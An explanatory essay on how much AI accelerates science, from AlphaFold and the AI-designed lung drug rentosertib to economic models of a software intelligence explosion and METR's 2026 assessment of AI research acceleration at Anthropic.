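A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Since the 1950s biologists have worked out these shapes by experiment, often by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them. One structure could take months or years. Reading the order of the amino acids is much easier, so researchers spent half a century trying to predict the shape from that order.

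Since 1994, researchers have compared methods for predicting protein structures every two years in a contest called CASP, using structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as accurate as an experimental structure. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was about 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 on the hardest proteins in 2018, and its second version reached 87 in 2020. The second version's median across all the proteins was 92. The biologist Andrei Lupas, whose group had been stuck on one protein for about ten years, had its structure half an hour after getting AlphaFold's prediction.

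In July 2022 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published predicted structures for about 200 million proteins, nearly all known proteins. Laboratories were then adding about 14,000 structures a year to the public archive, and at that pace would have needed about 14,000 years to add 200 million. The institute rated only about a third of the predictions highly accurate.

For structural biologists, AlphaFold's advance was close to overnight, but it depended on learning from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had collected over decades. Few other questions in biology have a comparable archive. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes AlphaFold's strength to that narrow, specialised data.

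The predictions quickly became useful in research. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and her colleagues used them to find previously unidentified enzymes of a related kind, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute. The effect on medicines is much harder to see. The US drug regulator approved 53 new drugs in 2020, 50 in 2024, and between 37 and 55 in each year in between. It is too early to judge AlphaFold's value for medicine from these counts, because a new drug commonly takes ten to fifteen years to develop, and one that began with a 2022 prediction would still be in trials. But knowing a protein's shape also doesn't settle the hardest question, whether blocking that protein would help a patient.

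### A lung drug from target to trial

Rentosertib has gone further in development than most drugs that began with AI. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it.

The company Insilico Medicine used one AI program to search papers, patents, and data from scarred tissue for a protein worth blocking. It picked TNIK. The doctor leading the current trial says nobody had previously linked that protein to fibrosis. A second program proposed molecules that would block it. The company took 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug, according to its paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

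Insilico announced that candidate in February 2021, so the search for a target must have begun around August 2019. Human trials follow in phases. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in a small group of patients, and Phase 3 tests the benefit in a larger group.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | about August 2019 | – |
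| Company announces a candidate drug | February 2021 | 18 |
| First person takes the drug | November 2021 | 9 |
| First Phase 2a patient | June 2023 | 19 |
| First Phase 2a results | November 2024 | 17 |
| First Phase 3 patient | September 2026 | 22 |
| Approval, if all goes well | late 2029 to late 2030 | 36 to 48 |

In the Phase 2a trial, 71 patients at 22 Chinese hospitals took either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on the highest once-daily dose gained 98.4 millilitres on average, while those on the placebo lost 20.3. A typical group had fewer than 20 patients, so chance could account for a good part of that difference. AJMC reported that the investigators asked for longer trials in a larger and more varied group.

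Insilico Medicine skipped the intermediate Phase 2b and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The Phase 3 trial should enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks. Insilico calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug designed with generative AI. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after Phase 3 starts "under favorable conditions", according to the announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026).

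### If the thinking had taken no time

Rentosertib would take between ten and eleven years from the first search to approval. If the first 18 months had consisted entirely of thinking, and AI had done it instantly, approval would come after 8.6 to 9.6 years, a saving of about 14%. By Amdahl's law, no speed-up of that stage could make the whole project even 1.2 times faster. The real saving would be smaller, because chemists also had to make the molecules and test them in cells and animals during those months.

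AI had probably already achieved much of the possible time saving. Insilico Medicine says early discovery usually takes two and a half to four years, while the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* says three to five. Against a baseline of four years, AI saved two and a half, and instantaneous thought would save at most another one and a half. Such comparisons tend to overstate how much time AI saves. Another review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, describes an earlier AI design project whose widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model.

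People also think during the later stages, when they plan trials, analyse results and review applications. Twenty-two months passed between the first Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient. Some of that time went to planning, but the company also had to raise money, negotiate with regulators, make the drug and sign up hospitals. Even if all 22 months were spent thinking, removing them along with the first 18 would still leave a project of about seven years.

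Biology would allow a shorter timeline, though. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and 52 weeks in Phase 3, or about 15 months in all, and animal tests and Phase 1 would add some months. Most of the remaining time goes into finding patients, getting permissions, manufacturing the drug and funding the work. A better drug designer can't remove those delays, but institutions could shorten many of them.

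### An enzyme in 21 hours

Anthropic set up a biology group with its own laboratory in spring 2026 and announced an early result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its scientists had asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of the enzymes, selected 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. An agent found that the gene for one of them was beside a repeating DNA pattern resembling CRISPR.

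The agents finished the search in less than a day, but they worked nearly 20,000 hours in total, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic estimates that the same analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months, so an agent evidently got much less done per hour than a scientist would.

Human scientists then did the laboratory work. Early experiments showed that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA, which suggests that the repeats have a function, but as of October nobody at Anthropic had determined what it was. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London said that the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge is "where most of the work lives", according to a CNN report that Scripps News carried. Investors reacted sooner, and shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement.

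The discovery may not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and his group had studied them since. He had shared unpublished drafts with Claude. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the enzymes, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't read those conversations. Mestre can't show that his work reached the model, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search more than they suggested. Outsiders can't judge how much guidance they gave, because they haven't published their exact prompts.

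Either way, finding the enzymes was probably not the slow part. If Mestre is right that they are the same ones, his group had them for four years and was still working on them when Claude's agents finished their 21-hour search.

CRISPR took even longer. Researchers in Japan noticed its odd repeats in 1987, others showed how to use it as an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first medicine based on it in late 2023. Whether AI could have shortened those 36 years depends on what was slowing the work at each point.

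### Amodei's compressed century

CRISPR is also a leading example in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes what AI might achieve if all goes well. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and can run as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how fast it could change the world.

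Amodei rejects the idea that greater intelligence would bring progress within seconds or days, because even geniuses have to build hardware and run experiments. He also rejects the idea that it would add very little. He borrows his approach from economics, using the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from more pilots. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a given task and what else that task needs.

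His list of other needs begins with the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and experiments often have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their many theories, and cleverer physicists would have the same trouble. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that a vast increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead. Human constraints include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Physical laws limit how fast signals can travel and how densely engineers can pack a chip.

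Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, though not the laws of physics. For example, better laboratory methods might replace some animal experiments. He also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the other limits will matter more to the pace of science.

He is optimistic about biology because he thinks a few discoveries drive most of its progress. These are mainly tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR and gene sequencing. He estimates that about one such discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could have been made years earlier, often on small budgets. If powerful AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in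 5 to 10 years.

He considers 100 years of progress in one year very unlikely, since too many experiments would have to work the first time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. The two views are compatible because he thinks AI can pursue many projects at once more easily than it can shorten any one of them.

The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. He points out that biologists knew of the repeats for 25 years before anyone turned them into an editing tool. But that delay was partly due to a lack of data. They could recognise the repeats as a defence against viruses only after matching them with viral DNA, and for much of that time they had sequenced too few viruses to do so. After the editing tool appeared in 2012, the first medicine took another eleven years, mostly spent on engineering and trials. If powerful AI led to ten more such tools in its first year,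 their first medicines would arrive after his decade was over, unless trials became much faster.

Amodei argues that much of the slowness in drug development comes from testing drugs that barely work, and that with drugs that work well the whole process might take about a year. His forecast depends on that figure. At rentosertib's pace, a drug that AI designed on the first day of the forecast period would take about nine years to reach patients, leaving no time for a second attempt.

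### Could better thinking shorten the wait?

Choosing experiments well already saves time in the laboratory. Insilico says it makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project. Claude designed small proteins that bind to a chosen target in a 48-hour session, a job that has usually taken engineers months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. It had up to 12,500 hours of processor time, equivalent to running about 260 top-end chips for the whole session. People still had to make the proteins to find out whether they worked, and Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that checking results costs more in experimental fields.

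Better choices could save far more in human trials, where roughly nine drugs in ten fail. If half succeeded, the same number of trials would yield five times as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. So far there is little sign of such an improvement. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, where drugs first have to show a benefit, about 40% passed, close to the historical average. The Phase 2 sample was very small, but the result fits the suspicion that AI has become good at designing safe molecules without yet becoming much better at identifying which ones patients need.

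Running more projects at once also produces more medicines, but none arrives sooner. If companies started ten times as many ten-year projects from now on, approvals would stay at today's level for a decade and then rise tenfold. That might seem sudden to patients, but doctors and regulators would have seen the trials in registers years earlier. Insilico has nominated 31 candidate drugs, of which 13 have clearance for human trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's Phase 3 trial for the same disease would need 32,000 patients, and hospitals would struggle to recruit them.

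Simulation would shorten the wait itself. AlphaFold replaced many experiments after training on an archive of protein structures, but nobody has an archive of comparable quality on how whole human bodies respond to new drugs, and collecting one would require many more trials. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) contrast mathematics and coding, where AI can learn from fast, reliable checks, with biology, where progress may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Partial simulations could still rule out some failing drugs before they reach patients.

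Amodei's point about drugs that barely work has a firm statistical basis. To compare a drug with a placebo under the usual standards, a trial needs roughly

n = 16σ²/δ²

patients in each group, where δ is the drug's average effect and σ measures how much patients vary. If lung capacity varies by 200 millilitres, a drug that adds 50 needs 256 patients in each group, while one that adds 100 needs 64 and one that adds 200 needs only 16. Doubling the effect therefore cuts the trial to a quarter of its size and makes recruitment much faster. But each patient still has to take the drug for as long as the question requires, and rare side effects don't show up in small groups.

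The pandemic showed how quickly institutions can develop and test treatments when they hurry. Moderna designed its coronavirus vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and US regulators authorised it that December. Nearly all of the eleven months went into making and testing it. Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient in March 2020 and showed by mid-June that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, saved lives among severely ill patients. Its organisers did this without powerful AI, by keeping the paperwork simple and enrolling thousands of hospital patients.

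Both trials also studied a fast-moving disease. Infections spread quickly enough to test the vaccine, and the steroid's effect on deaths was clear within 28 days. Lung scarring, by contrast, develops over years. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign of benefit instead of waiting for the final outcome, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When a randomised trial called CAST tested the assumption, patients given one of two such drugs died more than twice as often as those given a placebo.

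The problem is worst for ageing. Amodei predicts that medicine could double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, and he hopes that reliable early signs of ageing will let researchers test treatments quickly. But he admits in a footnote that people might not know by then whether they had succeeded. Proving that a treatment lets people live to 150 could mean waiting decades for patients to reach that age.

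## An intelligence explosion from software alone

Most of rentosertib's ten years is spent waiting for patients, permits and money. AI research involves far less of this waiting because its product is code and its experiments run on computers. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors only through better algorithms and training, on a fixed stock of chips. A company doesn't have to wait for new hardware, so it can use an improved system to develop the next one almost immediately.

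Software here means everything except the hardware, including the design of the neural network, how it learns, the choice of training data, and the tools and instructions that surround a finished model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the case for an intelligence explosion from software alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that software improvements halve the computing power needed for the same work about every six months.

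Full automation of AI research could sharply increase the number of researchers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained a system can afterwards run a huge number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, a day, and that an AI system generates about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

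That estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's systems, but Eth and Davidson warn that it may cost far more at first. If an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Efficiency gains would narrow the gap, but if efficiency doubled every six months, closing a thousandfold gap would take five years.

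### When each doubling gets shorter

Economists who study innovation often use the equation

dA/dt = A^(1−β)E^λ.

Here A is the quality of the software, usually measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given performance. E is research effort. The exponent λ describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

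(dA/dt)/A = E^λ/A^β.

As software improves, A^β rises and growth slows, unless research effort rises enough to compensate. While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software supplies the extra effort. If software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips, then E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

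(dA/dt)/A = k^λ A^(λ−β).

This rate rises with A if r = λ/β is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1. When r is above 1, the equation for dA/dt has A raised to a power above 1, so by Moravec's rule the growth is singular.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Doubling efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the two researchers need three months to write the next six papers, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write 18. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, each takes a quarter less time than the one before, as in the chip example, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

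### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged estimates of λ and β from computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39.

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for the efficiency of training, and round up to nine doublings:

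4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, progress that used to take a year takes about five weeks. If each doubling kept taking less time than the last, the equation would reach infinity about two months later.

The 17-month estimate could be too long, because the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson guess that this jump might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the doubling time starts at one month, the tenfold pace arrives in less than four months.

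The 17 months could also be too short. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, even though extra researchers usually get in one another's way. The estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β separately. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, β falls to 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 23 months. We can tell from r alone whether progress speeds up, but we need the gap between λ and β to know how quickly.

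The published estimates also allow r to be below 1. The 90% interval runs from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. If r is 0.73 and β stays at 1.01, λ is also about 0.73, and each doubling takes 21% longer than the last: 4.5 months, then 5.4, 6.6 and 8.

The table shows software quality under each assumption, starting from 1.

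| Months after full automation | r = 0.73 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 15 | 6.9 | 10 | 54 |
| 18 | 9.2 | 16 | about 1,900 |
| 24 | 15 | 40 | – (infinite in month 19) |

People outside the company would see only what it released. Suppose it released its best model every six months. With r at 1.39, the three releases in the first 18 months would be 2.6, 4.9 and nearly 150 times as good as their predecessors by this measure. With r at 0.73, they would be 2.5, 2.1 and 1.8 times as good. Outsiders could learn almost nothing from the first release about which case they were in. In the explosive case, they might take the second for an unusually good model. By the third, they would have had six months to respond to a change larger than all the earlier progress since automation began.

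Slowing progress could still be hard to keep up with if it began with a jump. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in under a year. They compare that very roughly with the present yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but this improvement would come when AI could already do the work of AI developers.

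### How well anyone knows r

Ho and Whitfill estimated research effort by counting published papers, and compared its growth with the pace of software improvement. Paper counts miss ideas that cross from one field to another. For example, language models use residual connections, borrowed from computer vision. If the true research effort includes universities and neighbouring fields, where effort has probably grown more slowly, r should be higher than the estimate. The figures for software improvement are also poor, because they are average growth rates over several years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady.

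They also tried a method that counts OpenAI's staff and computing power instead of papers. On a logarithmic scale, staff grew by about 0.85 a year after late 2022, and spending on computing power grew by about 1.3. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight because it takes roughly that share of research spending. The combined input then grew by about 1.15 a year, while the efficiency of language models grew by about 1.1. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in input gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

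Another, more important correction is needed because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together in the past, but only the number of researchers grows in a software explosion. If computing power accounts for two thirds of the research input, extra researchers supply only the remaining third, and the effective value of r falls by a factor of three. The central estimate for language models drops from about 1.9 to 0.6, and all the other estimates also end up below 1.

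### More thought or more experiments

That correction assumes a case halfway between substitutes and complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which better describes AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, computing power and chip rental prices.

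When pay rises relative to the price of chips, a company that can replace employees with chips will buy more chips per employee. Economists measure the strength of this response with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in relative pay leads the company to use 2% more computing power per employee. Employees and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels.

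Whitfill and Wu's baseline model treats the amount of computing power as an input to research. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies shifted heavily towards them. This gives a σ of 2.58, which suggests that chips and researchers are good substitutes.

Their alternative model assumes that the experiments used in research are close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so much that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if hiring more researchers couldn't replace them. In this model, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and researchers are strict complements.

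In the first case, a software explosion is possible if r is above 1. In the second case, a fixed supply of experiments eventually limits progress, no matter how many researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. But if β were negative, even a constant number of human researchers would make accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

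The second model probably describes the work better, since an algorithm that helps a small AI model may do nothing for a large one. But it relies more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. They warn that if the number changed a lot, the estimate could be badly wrong.

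Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute that experiments need. If someone found a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same discovery would also make the largest models better, so a company still couldn't run any more experiments at the new frontier.

A better reply is that researchers may not need such large experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. If small experiments predict large ones, a company could run up to a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips, but this would be a one-time gain unless the predictions kept getting better. AI researchers could also save computing power by finding design mistakes before an experiment starts and stopping it as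 soon as they have the result.

How much such a limit matters depends on how high it is. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which thought and computing power are mild complements (σ ≈ 0.83), so that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by only about 30 times. That would rule out an explosion towards infinity, but a decade of software progress would still take only four months.

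In the comments on the same post, Davidson accepts a reader's argument that even this limit may be too low. The reader argues that if the formula were right, either researchers or chips should have become a hard limit by now, because the ratio between them has changed by several orders of magnitude, but neither has. Davidson thinks the argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

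### Training runs and data

The largest training runs can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about half a month. A company would therefore have to shorten its training runs or improve a model without retraining it from scratch.

Eth and Davidson think more efficient software could both shorten training and improve the models. A company that makes training 30 times as efficient can train a model in a third of the time with ten times as much effective computing power. After nine doublings, software is 512 times as efficient. Cutting a three-month run to half a month uses a factor of six, which leaves a factor of about 85 for improving the model. On these figures, training time would slow the explosion without stopping it, at least until the time between generations reached the minimum that the chips and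 the method allowed.

Data could be harder to replace. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, training models on work that can be checked automatically has made up for this. The same method suits some AI research, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model scores higher.

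But such a check shows improvement only on what the test measures. A system might become far better at AI research without becoming equally good at medicine. Ho and Whitfill add that an explosion is less likely than the usual estimates suggest if most past software progress came from better data, though AI might also get better at producing and filtering data.

### A thousand times as many researchers

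The equation for software progress has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With λ at 1.40, having a thousand times as many researchers would cut the first doubling from 4.5 months to about 12 minutes, which is too short to finish a serious training run.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes adding the limit that a project can absorb only as many researchers as its tools and methods allow it to coordinate. Trammell calls these tools and methods "parallelization technology". They include programs that let teams of AI agents divide up a task and simulators that let them test several ideas at once. Better tools and methods raise the limit, but someone has to invent them first.

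Experiments also contain steps that have to happen in order. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but don't make any single experiment finish sooner. Copies of one model are easier to coordinate than people, because they can share notes and code without years of training, but they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

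If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual calculation with r still works. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the rest of the technology, an explosion happens later. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests that thousands of agents can already work usefully on one task, but that task was a proof, which needs no training runs. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same AI research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring its timing from r alone.

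### While people still do part of the work

The derivation of r starts from the point when AI can do every research task. Until then, the tasks that only people can do might delay the rest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this earlier period by separating progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

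The standard model treats the number of researchers and their ability as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In Tadepalli's example, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is hard to believe. The distinction between number and ability matters because adding copies of an AI system is much easier than making the system capable of new work.

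In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall speed, much as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks, but they must share the same chips, so each gets less computing power. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and research keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

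For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in what a unit of computing power can do (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the growth in research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, which is barely enough for an intelligence explosion from software alone.

The capability estimate is less direct, since nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR tests. If research tasks have a similar spread of lengths, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli estimates the capability version of r at 3.45, excluding the growth that came from extra computing power. On these figures, AI is learning new research tasks more than fast enough for an explosion, but its running costs may not be falling fast enough.

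Both estimates have wide margins of error. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since the efficiency estimate was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the model's other inputs would. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, but AI companies should be able to measure it for their own models.

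The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it isn't a reply to Whitfill and Wu. It also assumes that some work can always be done only by humans, so it never reaches full automation. If AI companies do automate everything, the efficiency condition still applies, but the capability condition no longer means much.

### Where the forecasters stand

Eth and Davidson first estimate r at roughly 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the chips in this scenario are fixed. Past researchers kept getting larger computers, and each increase in scale may have made new easy improvements possible. Eth and Davidson still call an explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody intervenes. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, but think the possibility is serious enough for governments to prepare now.

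The AI 2027 forecasters have become more cautious about how fast progress would accelerate. In their original model, each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In December 2025 they replaced it with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). "Research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, is central to the new model. Faster coding brings diminishing gains because the AI company being modelled runs short of computing power for experiments.

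| Model and assumption | What doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, r = 0.7 | software | 35% longer |
| AI Futures Project, median case | research speed-up, from better taste alone | 20% longer |
| Chan and colleagues, r = 1.39 | software | 24% shorter |
| AI 2027 | research speed-up | about 30% shorter |
| Eth and Davidson, r = 3 | software | 37% shorter |

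In the new model's median case, research taste alone does not cause an explosion. But in 38% of the simulations each doubling takes less time than the last, and in 17% the doublings shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes fast progress more likely. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gives a 30% chance that AI goes from automating all of a company's coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it takes less than three years. His forecast is much less certain than the timetable many readers took from AI 2027, but a 30% chance of such a short transition is still large.

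The December model also put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model, which had not properly accounted for diminishing returns and had treated labour as the only input to software progress. The forecasters have since reversed part of that change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

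These dates depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can test well. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Changing one of them, which controls whether longer tasks become easier to master, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Ord doubts that generation times can shrink towards zero, and he considers it entirely possible that self-improvement will only multiply the pace of progress, or fizzle out. But he thinks the standard equation may understate what AI could do. When A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing supply of equally clever workers, but AI could also work on becoming cleverer. Ord considers the lack of a model for this an important gap, which exists partly because researchers have no good way to measure intelligence.

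## The measured speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion depend on growth rates that outsiders usually have to guess from paper counts, staff numbers and news reports. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let staff from METR examine its internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and hold about 15 interviews with its employees. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

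### Two years of progress in one

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence for the speed-up comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score so that people can compare models evaluated on different tests. On Anthropic's version, the scores of the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

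METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that's right, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI makes its progress about two thirds faster than that.

People still run the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them, and METR judged that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A doubled pace does not by itself make progress look overnight. METR worries more about what comes next, because it saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. But METR isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

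### Reasons to doubt the figure

Nobody outside can check METR's judgement properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the published evidence as the weaker part of METR's case. That may overrate the removed evidence, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

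The published speed-up of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the data. Reasonable alternatives give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One explanation for the 1.4 figure is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If its real pace before October 2025 was a third higher than the index shows, the speed-up falls to 1.4.

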